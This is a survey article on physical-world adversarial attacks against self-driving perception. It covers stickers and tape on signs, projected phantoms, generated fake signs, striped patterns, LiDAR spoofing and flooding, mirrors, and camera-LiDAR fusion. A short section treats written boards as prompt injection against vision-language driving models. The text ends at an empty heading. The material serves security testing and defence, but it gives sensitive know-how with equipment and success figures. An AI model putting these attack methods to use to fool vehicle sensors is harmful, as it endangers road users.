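The mask $M$ limits the change $\delta$ to a few sticker-shaped areas of the sign. The non-printability score, NPS, grows when the design uses colours that a printer can't reproduce. $T_i$ shifts and tilts the stickers to match the sign in photograph $x_i$, and $J$ is the loss of the classifier $f$ for the target class $y^*$.

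"Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification" describes tests on a real stop sign with black and white stickers on it. The researchers trained a classifier on 17 common American signs and tested it from 15 combinations of distance and angle, up to 40 feet away. It labeled the stop sign "Speed Limit 45" every time. They then filmed the sign with a phone from a car moving at up to 20 mph and checked every tenth frame, and the classifier made the same error in 84.8% of those frames. A second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, labeled a similarly altered stop sign "Speed Limit 80" in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the frames.

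The scoring rule counts an error only if the classifier correctly reads an unaltered sign from the same distance and angle. This control keeps errors caused by blur or distance from being counted as successful attacks.

The experiment tested models under a white-box attack, using a phone camera in place of a car's. The researchers cut the sign out of each picture by hand. When they cropped less carefully, the attack caused the intended error less often, 70% of the time for one classifier and 60% for the other. A car must first find the sign in the whole scene, using an object detector. Eykholt's group shared its data for *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), and *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes that paper as showing that leading detectors withstood the stickers. Within months, Eykholt's group had an improved version of the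 attack that fooled YOLO, a widely used family of detectors.

Eykholt and colleagues expected a car to take a majority vote over several frames. An attack that causes misclassification in 84.8% of frames would easily win such a vote, but later tests on production cars suggest that many of them work differently.

### A taped speed limit and a projected pedestrian

*Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), by the security company McAfee, describes tests of the sticker attack on two 2016 Tesla models with a Mobileye camera system. The researchers first designed stickers that made their own webcam-based classifier read a 35 mph sign as 45. Similar stickers made the Teslas display a limit of 85. The team then reduced the number of stickers to see when the error would stop. A single short strip of black tape was still enough to cause it, so the production camera was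 easier to fool than the laboratory model.

One of the researchers owned a Tesla whose cruise control could adopt the speed limit that the camera read. With the taped sign, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before it reached that speed. This happened only when the driver switched on cruise control in a particular way. Even so, the test traced the error from the altered sign to the car's speed, which few later studies have done on a production car.

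McAfee informed Tesla in September 2019 and Mobileye in October. Both companies welcomed the research but announced no plans to fix the cameras already in use. Mobileye said that newer versions handled such signs, and the tape did not fool a 2020 camera in a very limited test, but many cars still had the older camera. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at Duke University, told Fortune (2020) that the problem was not specific to the two companies. McAfee said that someone could feasibly use such an attack to cause harm, but called the work "highly academic" at that stage.

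Nassi and colleagues, also in 2020, used images without adversarial patterns. They projected a picture of a pedestrian onto a closed road in front of a Tesla Model X with cruise control set to 18 mph. The car braked to 14 mph, although its radar and ultrasonic sensors had nothing solid to detect. In another test, the team hid a stop sign for half a second in a video advertisement and played the ad on a television screen beside the road, as a stand-in for a hacked billboard. The Tesla, driving on Autopilot, stopped in the middle of the road.

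In a further test of how briefly the picture could appear, the car detected every projected stop sign that lasted longer than about 0.4 seconds. Both attacks are appearing attacks, and they exploit the fact that a detector trained only on real objects has had no examples of projections to reject. They are also easy for a tester to try, since they need no gradient, surrogate model or knowledge of the car's software.

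### Three published attacks on four production cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, covered more manufacturers than the tests on Teslas. The researchers borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from best-selling brands in the United States. To keep the results anonymous, they list five models (the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) and say that they tested four of them.

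The study concentrated on hiding attacks, because a driver-assistance system that misses signs has lost its function. The researchers chose the three published attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests: RP2 (the detector version of Eykholt's stickers), SIB and FTE. None had public code, so the team rebuilt them with advice from the original researchers. On the models used in the original papers, the rebuilt attacks succeeded in 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of cases, compared with the published 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8%, so poor copying is unlikely to explain the results that followed.

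Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs, with one car recognising both, so there were five pairs of car and sign. The team built each of three attacks on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which made 30 combinations to test. For each combination, the car drove towards the sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of an empty car park, on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. Every car passed every run with unaltered signs.

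| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Car-and-sign pairs defeated, YOLO v5 surrogate | Car-and-sign pairs defeated, Faster R-CNN surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations failed in every run. The other two worked in all three runs, and both made the same car miss a stop sign. No attack hid the speed limit sign from that car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

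The attacks also ranked differently on production cars than on research models. RP2, which had the lowest published transfer rate, defeated a production car, while FTE, which had the highest, defeated none. A tester who used only FTE would have missed the vulnerable car. The choice of surrogate model mattered just as much, since RP2 worked only when built on Faster R-CNN and SIB only when built on YOLO v5.

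Three runs are too few to establish a rate for any one combination. At the 95% confidence level, three successes in three runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, and three failures with a rate as high as 63%. The overall figure is much more precise because it comes from 90 runs, though runs on the same car are not fully independent. Wang and colleagues also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This looks too high, because it counts all the cars sold by five brands, while the study tested one model from each of four.

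### How storing a sign defeats a hiding attack

While looking for the cause of the low success rate, Wang and colleagues found that most of the cars stored signs. They parked each car, held up a sign in front of it for one to three seconds, then removed it. After 20 to 60 seconds, they drove past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars behaved in every run as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for at most about three seconds, but these cars kept it until they had passed the location.

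This changes what an attacker has to achieve. Suppose that a car has $m$ separate moments at which it could detect and store a sign on the way past. A hiding attack has to succeed at all of them, because one correct detection puts the sign in memory. An appearing attack needs to succeed only once. If the attack succeeds with probability $p$ at each moment and the moments are independent,

$$P_{\text{hide}} = p^{m} \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1-(1-p)^{m}$$

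| Success at each moment | Number of moments | Hiding attack | Appearing attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 50% | 5 | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 90% | 5 | 59% | 99.999% |
| 90% | 20 | 12% | almost exactly 100% |

If two attacks are equally likely to succeed at each moment, the one that makes an object appear is at least as likely to succeed overall as one that must work at every moment, because it needs to work only once.

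The number of moments is $m = d/(vt)$, where $d$ is the distance at which the car can detect the sign, $v$ is the car's speed, and $t$ is the time it needs to store a detection. The memory test showed that one second was long enough, though the cars may need less. Wang and colleagues assume two to five moments at normal driving speeds. Their own tests probably had far more, because a car at 5 mph takes about 20 seconds to cover 45 metres. They chose the slow speed for safety, but it made the attack harder. A hiding attack that failed on the car park roof might work better at 30 mph, which researchers could check by testing at several speeds.

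Measured success also varies with distance, so the researchers divide the approach into $n$ segments. With $f_i$ as the share of frames in segment $i$ in which the attack hides the sign, the formula becomes

$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,m/n}$$

The exponent is the number of storage moments that fall in each segment. When the attacker had full knowledge of the YOLO model, RP2 hid the stop sign in every frame from 25 to 30 metres away, but in only 10% of frames from 5 to 10 metres. The average over six segments was 56.8%, but at 30 mph the formula gives about 15% if a car needs a full second to store a sign, and 2% if it needs half a second. Wang and colleagues averaged over a range of speeds and storage times and obtained 6.6%. By the same calculation, SIB fell from 87.1% to 45.1% and FTE from 47.5% to 5.2%.

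Attack designers who report only the average success rate over frames can therefore improve the wrong measure. One published refinement of appearing attacks raised that average from under 70% to over 80%. But against a car that stores the signs it detects, the estimated success rate rises only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler attack was already almost certain to work at least once. Designers of hiding attacks should look at the worst segment instead.

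The cars' memory for signs only partly explains why the attacks failed on them. The one car that did not store signs still resisted all six attacks tried on it, and the one car that missed stop signs did store them. The attacks may have transferred poorly to most of the manufacturers' models. When the researchers tried their rebuilt attacks on six other research models, the signs disappeared in 39.1% of frames on average, which the formula converted to 12.6%, still higher than the cars' 6.67%.

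The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Consecutive frames show nearly the same picture, so an attack that works in one will often work in the next. If each run had 20 independent moments, a hiding attack would need an almost 99% chance of success at each moment to have an even chance of succeeding in three runs in a row. Two of the 30 combinations succeeded in all three runs, and the other 28 failed in all three. This pattern suggests that success depends more on whether an attack suits a particular car's model than on independent chances at each moment. The formula helps explain why an average over frames misleads, but it can't replace a test in which the car drives past the sign.

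Attacks that make a camera read one sign as another, such as McAfee's tape, do not fit either formula. Their success depends on whether a later reading replaces the stored one. If it does, the camera has to misread a speed limit sign at close range, just before the car passes it. Otherwise, the attack succeeds if the first reading is wrong.

### False signs that look like street art

The formula predicts that production cars should be much more vulnerable to false signs than to hidden ones. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence so far. Its attack, DiffSign, uses an image generator to make pictures that look like graffiti or logos but that a detector identifies as a traffic sign. An attacker could print one on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van without touching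 any real sign.

The researchers first tested DiffSign on research models. With printed pictures at different distances, angles and light levels, the attack succeeded 83.3% of the time on average. In a digital comparison, they pasted each attack's pictures into 1,000 street and other scenes and ran eight detectors. DiffSign averaged 82.7%, while the older SIB attack averaged 17.0%. SIB reached 98.6% on the detector it was built on but mostly less than 5% on the others, which suggests that its designers had fitted the pattern too closely to that one detector.

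Ma and colleagues then drove two production cars past their pictures, ten times for each arrangement, clearing the cars' memory between runs. The cars displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a children-crossing sign in 97% of the runs. This is far above the 6.67% for hiding attacks, as expected from the formula. However, the cars, the signs and the attack method were all different, so memory can't explain the whole difference. The experimenters watched only the display, so the test does not show whether either car would have braked.

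In simulated braking tests, a car stopped for DiffSign's false stop sign in all ten runs and for the older attacks in none. The car's detector did recognise some of the older attacks at short range, but too late for the car to react. In a physical comparison on one detector, SIB worked only from about 15 metres and DiffSign from 30. One detection may be enough to put a false sign on the dashboard, but to affect the driving, the detection has to come early enough.

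The pictures are also more conspicuous than the idea suggests. In a survey of 121 people, only 21% thought DiffSign's picture contained a real stop sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one, but just 41% thought it was the kind of image they might see in daily life. Few drivers would mistake such a picture for a real stop sign, though many might find it out of place.

Another experiment by the same group suggests why such pictures are possible. The group generated stop signs that each lacked a usual feature and showed them to people and detectors. People recognised only 19% of the signs without the word "STOP", while detectors recognised 82%. Detectors did worse on signs without the octagonal shape, recognising 62%. People seem to rely mainly on the word and detectors more on shape and colour, so an attacker can remove the word and keep the features the detector uses.

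### Striped patterns and false distances

A camera can also recognise an object correctly and misjudge how far away it is. Some vehicles and robots estimate distance with stereo vision, using two cameras side by side. A nearby object appears in noticeably different positions in the two pictures, and a distant one in almost the same position. If $B$ is the gap between the cameras, $F$ their focal length in pixels and $s$ the shift between the pictures, the distance is

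$$Z = \frac{F B}{s}$$

To measure the shift, the software has to match each point in one picture with the same point in the other. Repeating stripes make this ambiguous because each stripe looks like its neighbours. If the cameras are 0.3 metres apart and have a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object 15 metres away has a shift of 20 pixels. If the object has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, the software may match a stripe with the next one along and measure a shift of 25 or 15 pixels. The object then seems to be 12 or 20 metres away.

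University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that such patterns can mislead several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. A team led by Sara Rampazzi projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system then judged part of it to be close enough to trigger a response such as braking, though it was actually farther away. The team used simulations as well as a real vehicle and sensors at a controlled test site. The announcement shows that the effect occurs on real equipment but gives no success rates.

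Rampazzi points out that fences and other regular structures can cause the same error without an attacker. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to test for this error even if they consider deliberate attacks unlikely. More training pictures may not solve the problem, because the matching step has no way to tell two identical stripes apart.

### Attacks on models that steer

Sign recognition is one part of a driving system. End-to-end driving models turn camera images directly into steering and speed, so a tester can measure how an attack affects the driving. How much the test reveals depends on whether the car's reaction changes what the camera records next.

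In *UniAda*, Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026) used full knowledge of the model to calculate one faint pattern for each recorded driving video, then added it to every frame. Across three driving models, the average steering error ranged from 3.54° to 29°, and the speed error from 11 to 22 km/h. However, the model's output doesn't affect the next frame of a recording. If a real car steered a few degrees off course, its camera would record the road from a new position, and the model might then correct the error or make it worse. The attack also requires access to the car's camera images.

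In a closed-loop test, each driving action changes the scene that follows. In *AD2*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) ran one in the CARLA driving simulator with two models, Transfuser and Interfuser, which use other sensors as well as cameras. They scored each drive by multiplying the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each offence. For example, hitting another car multiplies the score by 0.6, so a complete route with two such collisions scores 36. Blurring every camera frame, to imitate the effect of sound waves on a camera's stabiliser, cut Transfuser's score from 100 to 0.13 and Interfuser's from 74 to 1.5.

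Other results were erratic. Transfuser got stuck near the start when high-severity simulated electromagnetic interference affected every frame, but drove perfectly when the interference affected every fourth frame. Interfuser sometimes scored higher under attack than without it, up to 100, because it normally drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. All the drives used one 1,130-metre route. The heavy blur clearly causes failures, but the smaller differences between settings could be due to chance. The simulated attacks also corrupted the camera's output, so they provide little evidence about altered signs.

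Small robot vehicles are an inexpensive way to test attacks on hardware. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, used two research platforms, JetRacer and Yahboom, and took their main measurements on the Yahboom. In each of ten trials per attack, it followed a track normally for five seconds and then drove under attack for eight. False lane lines projected onto the floor changed its steering by an average of 0.27 on the vehicle's control scale. PGD, which the researchers ran in the vehicle's own software, changed it by 0.42.

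Delay also contributed to PGD's larger effect. Calculating the attack increased the processing time per frame by 3,360% and cut the frame rate by more than two thirds, so the vehicle was steering on old images. The projector added no such delay. Testers comparing attacks on real hardware should therefore record the frame rate too, or calculate the pattern in advance. These vehicles have a single camera and move at one to two metres per second, so the results can't be scaled up to a car with several sensors and a separate braking system.

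### Written signs and vision-language models

Some experimental robots and cars take their directions from a vision-language model, which accepts both pictures and text. These models can read any writing in view, whereas a traffic-sign detector detects only signs on a fixed list. An attacker could therefore try holding up a board with "turn left here" written on it, without computing a gradient or disguising the message. Prompt injection against web agents uses the same principle.

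None of the vehicle experiments above tested whether a written instruction can change a vehicle's planned route, and success against sign detectors is weak evidence either way. A tester could show the model the same scene with an instruction on the board, with unrelated words of the same length, and with the board blank. If the planned route changes only for the instruction, the meaning of the words caused the change. The tester could then repeat the test in a closed loop, because a collision-avoidance system might block the manoeuvre even if the model follows the instruction. A vehicle cannot safely ignore all writing, because it may have to obey a handwritten "road closed" notice.

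### Planning a test on a whole car

Tests on cars are slow. Wang and colleagues needed more than two hours per car to make three passes of each of 14 signs, and they estimated that 30 passes per sign would take at least ten hours, during which the light would change completely. A tester can use research models and a simulator to discard weak designs, but should keep several different attacks and surrogate models for the tests on the car. Those tests should also include simple changes such as tape, a covered sign or a projected picture, because they cost little and have already worked.

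Each pass by the car should count as one trial, even if the video contains hundreds of frames, because frames from a single approach are too similar to count separately. If an attack fails in each of 30 independent passes, its true success rate could still be almost 10%. That may be far too high for a false stop sign on a motorway, so the tester should concentrate the passes on the few combinations of attack and sign that could do the most damage.

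Each session should include unaltered signs under the same conditions. The team also has to clear any stored sign between passes, because the car may otherwise display a sign from the previous pass, which would make a hiding attack look like a failure and an appearing attack look like a success. The team should also log what the display shows separately from what the car does. McAfee's Tesla showed 85 mph whenever the tape worked, but it accelerated only when the driver had switched on cruise control in the right way.

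## Testing laser sensors against vehicles that are not there

A single camera image does not measure distance directly, so many self-driving vehicles also carry LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. LiDAR works in the dark and can detect objects more than 200 metres away. However, it cannot always distinguish echoes of its own pulses from another laser, so an attacker can use a laser to make it record false distances, which is called spoofing. The first studies tried to make cars detect vehicles that were not there. This has become harder on newer sensors, but attackers can still make many of them miss real objects.

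### From laser pulses to detected objects

A LiDAR fires a short pulse in a known direction and waits for the echo. The pulse travels to the object and back at the speed of light $c$, so an echo that arrives after a delay $\Delta t$ comes from a distance of

$$d = \frac{c\,\Delta t}{2}$$

An echo from 10 metres away returns after about 67 nanoseconds, and an error of one nanosecond shifts the measured distance by 15 centimetres. The Velodyne VLP-16, an older sensor that researchers have attacked more than any other, detects echoes for about 667 nanoseconds after each pulse, long enough for one to return from 100 metres away. It has 16 lasers at different vertical angles and spins to cover every horizontal direction. Each echo gives one point in space, and the points from a full turn form a point cloud. The beams get farther apart with distance, so an unobstructed car just ahead may return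 2,000 points and a distant one only a few dozen.

A detector then finds objects among the points. Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, first uses a map to discard points that are not on the road. It divides the ground into a grid and summarises the points in each cell by their number, height and brightness. A neural network estimates how likely each cell is to be part of an obstacle. The software joins neighbouring cells with high estimates, drops groups with low confidence, draws a box around each remaining group and tracks the boxes from frame to frame. Among other detectors, PointPillars sorts the points into vertical columns, and PointRCNN works on individual points.

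### Creating and erasing points

If an attacker's pulse arrives while the sensor is detecting light and is stronger than the real echo, the sensor calculates the distance from the false pulse. For example, the echo from a wall 30 metres away arrives after 200 nanoseconds. A false pulse that arrives after 40 nanoseconds creates a point at 6 metres, and the wall's point disappears. The false point lies on the same beam, because the timing controls only the distance. To draw the shape of a car, the attacker has to know where the sensor will measure next and when, which requires a predictable scan.

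Erasing an object can take less knowledge. If the sensor's scan is predictable, the attacker can make the object's points appear so close that the sensor discards them as unreliable. Otherwise, the attacker can flood the sensor with rapid pulses, which scatter the object's points at random along their beams.

After changing the point cloud, an attacker must still fool the detector. In an appearing attack, the detector must accept the false points as an object. In a hiding attack, too few real points must remain for the detector to recognise the object. In one test on a pedestrian, the attacking laser seemed to need to remove at least 95% of the points before the detector failed completely.

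### Sixty points that pass for a car

Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, fired a laser at a VLP-16 lidar sensor indoors. They could create about 100 false points across 8° of its horizontal view, about 60 of them stable. They then added false points to recordings from streets in Sunnyvale, California, and ran Apollo's detector on them. Blind spoofing never made Apollo report an obstacle, whether they replayed captured patterns, placed those patterns at 100 angles around the car, or tried 100 random patterns of 160 points at 4 to 6 metres.

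The researchers next optimised the placement of the points using full knowledge of Apollo. Their attack could shift, rotate and stretch a captured pattern within the limits of the laser. The loss function favoured a high obstacle probability and high confidence in the grid cells near the target position, because Apollo later filters on these two values. Ordinary gradient search often got stuck because the loss changed erratically over small movements and hardly at all over large ones. Starting from many positions across the target area raised the average success rate from 18.9% to 43.3%. With 60 points, the rate reached about 75%.

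Apollo's design made the attack easier. Its grid loses most height information, so the software grouped reflections from the road surface with the false points. One phantom made from 20 false points contained 283 points in all.

When Cao and colleagues replayed the attack in Apollo's simulation tool, the system decided to brake from 43 km/h to a standstill within one second, a deceleration of about 12 m/s², which is more than most cars can manage. The tool doesn't model the car's physics and moves the car exactly as the software plans, so the test shows that the decision was dangerous but not how a real car would stop. In a second scenario, a phantom kept a car waiting at a traffic light after it had turned green.

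### Why detectors accept so few points

A real car at that distance returns more than thirty times as many points as the attack used. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) suspected that detectors accept so few points as a car because they have to recognise cars that are far away or partly hidden behind others. To check, they took the points of 200 cars from KITTI, a widely used collection of recorded drives. Half of the cars were partly hidden and half were more than 30 metres away. They moved each set of points to an unobstructed spot 5 to 8 metres ahead, where a real car would return far more points. Apollo, PointPillars and PointRCNN still detected every one, mostly with almost the same confidence.

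An attacker can therefore copy the points of a half-hidden car without needing access to the model. In tests on about 15,000 recorded point clouds, patterns of more than 60 points succeeded over 80% of the time on each of the three detectors. The researchers also used the 2019 method to optimise 20 patterns against Apollo, and all 20 failed on the other two detectors. In nearly all of these tests, they inserted the points digitally, and they ran only preliminary laser experiments in the laboratory.

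As PointPillars and PointRCNN became more accurate during training, the attack succeeded more often. Adding false patterns to the training data lowered the success rate only from 83.6% to 70.1% on PointPillars and from 88.3% to 79.7% on PointRCNN. It also made both detectors much worse at finding real cars in difficult positions.

A check based on physics worked better. A solid car blocks laser beams, so if many beams pass through a detected car and hit something behind it, the detection is probably false. Sun and colleagues used this check in a defence called CARLO, which cut the attack's average success rate to 5.5%. A redesigned detector that makes more use of the sensor's viewpoint cut it to 2.3%. Both defences assume the attacker can create only part of a car, and the threat model allowed at most 200 false points.

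Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) overcame that limit in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* by improving the laser equipment. They created more than 6,000 points on a VLP-16, across more than 80° of its view, which is enough to draw a complete nearby car without exploiting any weakness in the detector.

### Random timing and pulse fingerprints

The same study, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2024, covered nine commercial sensors, three from an older generation and six newer ones. The researchers measured injection on seven of them and could create a chosen shape only on the VLP-16. They could not do so even on the closely related VLP-32c, because it fires two lasers at once and the false points come in pairs at the same distance.

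Five of the newer sensors randomly vary the time between pulses. Manufacturers added this feature to stop nearby LiDARs from interfering with each other, but it also prevents an attacker from predicting the next pulse. An error of 20 nanoseconds puts the false point 3 metres from where the attacker intended. In simulations based on the sensors' measured timing, the success rate of attacks that make a false object appear to one version of PointPillars fell from 100% to an average of 30%.

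The protection depended heavily on the detector's training data. A PointPillars model trained on the nuScenes dataset still detected the false car every time, while the version used in Apollo did so only 10% of the time. The nuScenes model recognised a car from as few as 10 randomly chosen points. This sensitivity made it easy to fool with false points but made real cars harder to hide. A tester who runs only one kind of attack could therefore recommend a change that makes the other kind easier.

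Random timing gives less protection against flooding, because the attacker doesn't need to predict anything. In an outdoor test, Sato and colleagues made five parked cars disappear from Apollo's detector for more than 10 seconds. They also simulated a car driving at 40 km/h towards a stationary one. When the attack began at least 18 metres away, the car crashed in all ten drives at each distance, both with older sensors and with a newer one that uses random timing. With the Hesai XT32, which uses pulse fingerprints, the car did not crash in any of the 70 drives under attack.

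A sensor with pulse fingerprints seems to send two pulses for each measurement, change the gap between them, and accept an echo only if the gap matches. The match has to allow a small timing error, $T_{\text{tol}}$. If an attacker's pulses arrive at intervals of $T_a$, the chance that a false echo gets through is, ideally,

$$P = \min\left(1,\; \frac{T_{\text{tol}}}{T_a}\right)$$

When the attacker's pulses are ten times as far apart as the tolerance, about one false echo in ten gets through. Firing pulses more often raises that share, but it also heats the laser and weakens it.

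A year later, *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, presented an adaptive attack that gets around this limit by firing only while the sensor is scanning the object to be hidden. The attack needs rough knowledge of the scan, but not of each pulse. Against the XT32, the sensor that had prevented every simulated crash, it removed 96% of the points in a window 20° wide in the laboratory. Outdoors, it kept Apollo's detector from finding a parked car 12 metres away, with a 98% success rate over 15 seconds.

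Manufacturers could make fingerprints more complex, but eye-safety limits restrict the total laser power. If each measurement uses $N$ pulses instead of one, each pulse can have only $1/N$ of the power, and the sensor's range falls to roughly $1/\sqrt{N}$ of its original value. Four pulses would cut a range of 200 metres to 100. Some sensors use a wavelength that eyes tolerate better, which would allow more power for fingerprints, but neither study tested one. Random timing doesn't reduce the range, so it is worth having even though it doesn't prevent flooding.

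Software can also look for the attack itself. Flooding produces a scatter of random points that is rare otherwise, and a car that recognises this pattern could slow down. Slowing down would make a crash less serious, but an attacker who only wanted to disrupt traffic would still succeed.

### A pedestrian hidden from a car at 60 km/h

Earlier laser attacks on moving targets had been limited to 5 km/h and 15 metres. For the NDSS conference in 2025, Sato and colleagues built a roadside device that finds a LiDAR by the infrared light it emits and keeps a laser aimed at it from about 110 metres. On a private road, a person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof past a pedestrian standing 2 metres from the lane, four times at each of six speeds. The researchers tested the hiding attacks on two newer sensors. They flooded the Livox Horizon because its timing is random, and used the adaptive attack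 on the Hesai AT128 because it has fingerprints.

The published tables give the success rate under attack and the detection rate without it. Subtracting the detection rate from 100% shows how often each detector missed the pedestrian anyway:

| Distance to pedestrian | Livox, missed without attack | Livox, attack success at 60 km/h | AT128, missed without attack | AT128, attack success at 60 km/h |
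|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

On the Livox sensor, the attack hid the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away. The paper gives 20 metres as the braking distance at 60 km/h, not counting reaction time. If the system took half a second to react, the car would travel another 8 metres before braking and could not stop in time.

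The results for the AT128 are more mixed. The attack clearly worked beyond 30 metres, but at 20 to 30 metres the detector missed the pedestrian about as often without it. The researchers attribute the lower success at this range to their device sometimes failing to pick up the sensor's light. Because the detector did so poorly even without the attack, the test can't show how well the attack works at this range. The percentages also combine many measurements from only four passes, so they are less precise than they look.

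Injection worked at 60 km/h on the VLP-32c, an older sensor with a predictable scan. The attack created a false wall averaging about 1,000 points when the car was 20 to 30 metres from it. In this experiment, the researchers counted points but did not test whether a car would brake. Random timing on newer sensors would prevent this kind of attack.

They then attacked a small research vehicle that drove itself with Autoware, another open-source driving system. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres before an inflatable car. During the flooding attack, it drove into the car. When the laser created a false wall, the vehicle stopped for as long as the attack lasted. For safety and because space was limited, it drove at no more than 5 km/h in the hiding test and 15 km/h in the injection test.

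Both of these tests used the older VLP-32c sensor and a detector that groups nearby points without using a neural network. The tests at 60 km/h used newer sensors for the hiding attacks, but a human was driving. No experiment in the study combined a newer sensor, high speed and software driving the car.

The device cost about $2,300, plus roughly $11,400 for laboratory instruments and a laptop. It is designed for a straight, flat road and a LiDAR at a known height, and it can track only one sensor.

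### Mirrors, gaps in the road and tape

Mirrors can mislead a LiDAR without a laser, because the sensor assumes that every pulse travels in a straight line. If a mirror redirects the pulse to another object and the echo returns by the same route, the measured distance is

$$d_{\text{measured}} = d_{\text{sensor to mirror}} + d_{\text{mirror to object}}$$

If a mirror 6 metres from the sensor reflects a laser pulse onto an object 4 metres from the mirror, the sensor records a point 10 metres away, behind the mirror. If the pulse lands on the road instead, the software may detect clear road where an obstacle stands.

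Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, tested both effects with a newer Ouster sensor and mirrors that cost about $60. A mirror in front of a traffic cone removed the cone from the point cloud at every angle they tried, and Autoware's map showed free space where the cone stood. In the first trials, the car stood still 4 metres from the cone. Hiding a cone this way is also a limited threat, because the attacker has to put a mirror in the road, where a driver or a camera might notice it.

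The attack also made a moving vehicle detect a phantom, an object that was not there. The researchers placed mirrors at the corner of a junction and drove a Kia Soul towards them. With a small mirror area, Autoware's neural detector reported an unknown object. With larger areas, it reported a car with 65% and then 74% confidence. When the software drove the vehicle at 8 km/h, the vehicle stopped whenever the attack created a phantom in its path. Depending on the mirror's angle, it stopped before the turn or abruptly in the middle of it.

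Random timing and pulse fingerprints do not help here, because the echoes come from the sensor's own pulses. A thermal camera could help. In tests by Yahia and colleagues, it showed no heat at the phantom's position, and the mirror appeared cooler than the road. Hot weather can reduce this contrast, and the low resolution of thermal cameras makes small or distant mirrors hard to detect.

A material that reflects little light back to the sensor can produce a phantom in another way. In *Invisible but Detected* (2025), Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues laid mirror sheets flat on the road. The sheets left a gap in the point cloud similar to the shadow behind a real car, and detectors reported a car without any points from one. In physical tests, PointPillars made this mistake 100% of the time at 10 metres and 98% of the time at 15 metres. A second detector made it 98% of the time at 10 metres.

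The probable cause is in the training data. Of the 28,242 cars labelled in KITTI, 332 had no points, and about 10% had ten or fewer. The labellers could see these cars in photographs, so the detectors learned to infer some cars from shadows alone. Kobayashi and colleagues demonstrated the attack only on models trained with KITTI, and a company that labels its data differently may not have the problem. They also propose a defence, BBValidator, which stopped every attack in their tests with little loss of ordinary accuracy.

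Tape over part of the sensor's window should also leave a gap in the data, because it blocks the outgoing beams. An attacker would have to reach the car, but mud or snow could have a similar effect. A tester can cover part of the window and check that the vehicle reports a blocked sensor instead of treating the missing area as open road.

### Checking the LiDAR against a camera

Many driving systems combine laser sensors with cameras, which is called sensor fusion. Simple spoofing works poorly against these systems because a false car made of laser points doesn't appear in the camera image. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found that the success rate of simple spoofing fell below 1% on some algorithms.

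They then designed an attack consistent with the camera image. A camera shows the direction of a car more precisely than its distance, so the attacker places the false points in line with a real car. Suppose a real car is 40 metres ahead and the false points are at 15 metres in the same direction. The camera shows a car in that direction, the LiDAR gives the wrong distance, and the software may brake for a car at 15 metres. Points placed behind the real car can make it seem farther away, which could lead to a collision.

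All eight algorithms in the study, five of which combined a camera with LiDAR, were vulnerable to this attack. The attacker needed to know only the approximate position of a real car, and nothing about the model. A random cluster of points worked about as well as the outline of a car. The attack also got past existing defences such as CARLO. Over several frames, it misled Apollo's tracking and control in a driving simulator.

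The researchers showed with a laser that the attack is physically possible, but most of their more than 75 million test cases used recorded or simulated data. They also assumed that the attacker could place up to 200 points at a chosen distance. The clusters in their tests were accurate to about 10 centimetres along the beam. Random timing on newer sensors can cause errors of metres, so it would probably protect against this attack better than the camera does.

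Sensor fusion can't safely resolve every disagreement between a camera and a laser sensor. If the system reports an object only when both sensors detect it, phantoms are harder to create, but an attacker can hide a real object by fooling either sensor. If one detection is enough, fooling either sensor can create a phantom, though real objects are harder to hide. Attackers could also target both sensors at once, since projected images can fool cameras. Testers should therefore run appearing and hiding attacks on the complete fused system, even if each detector has passed its own tests.

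### What remains untested on robotaxis

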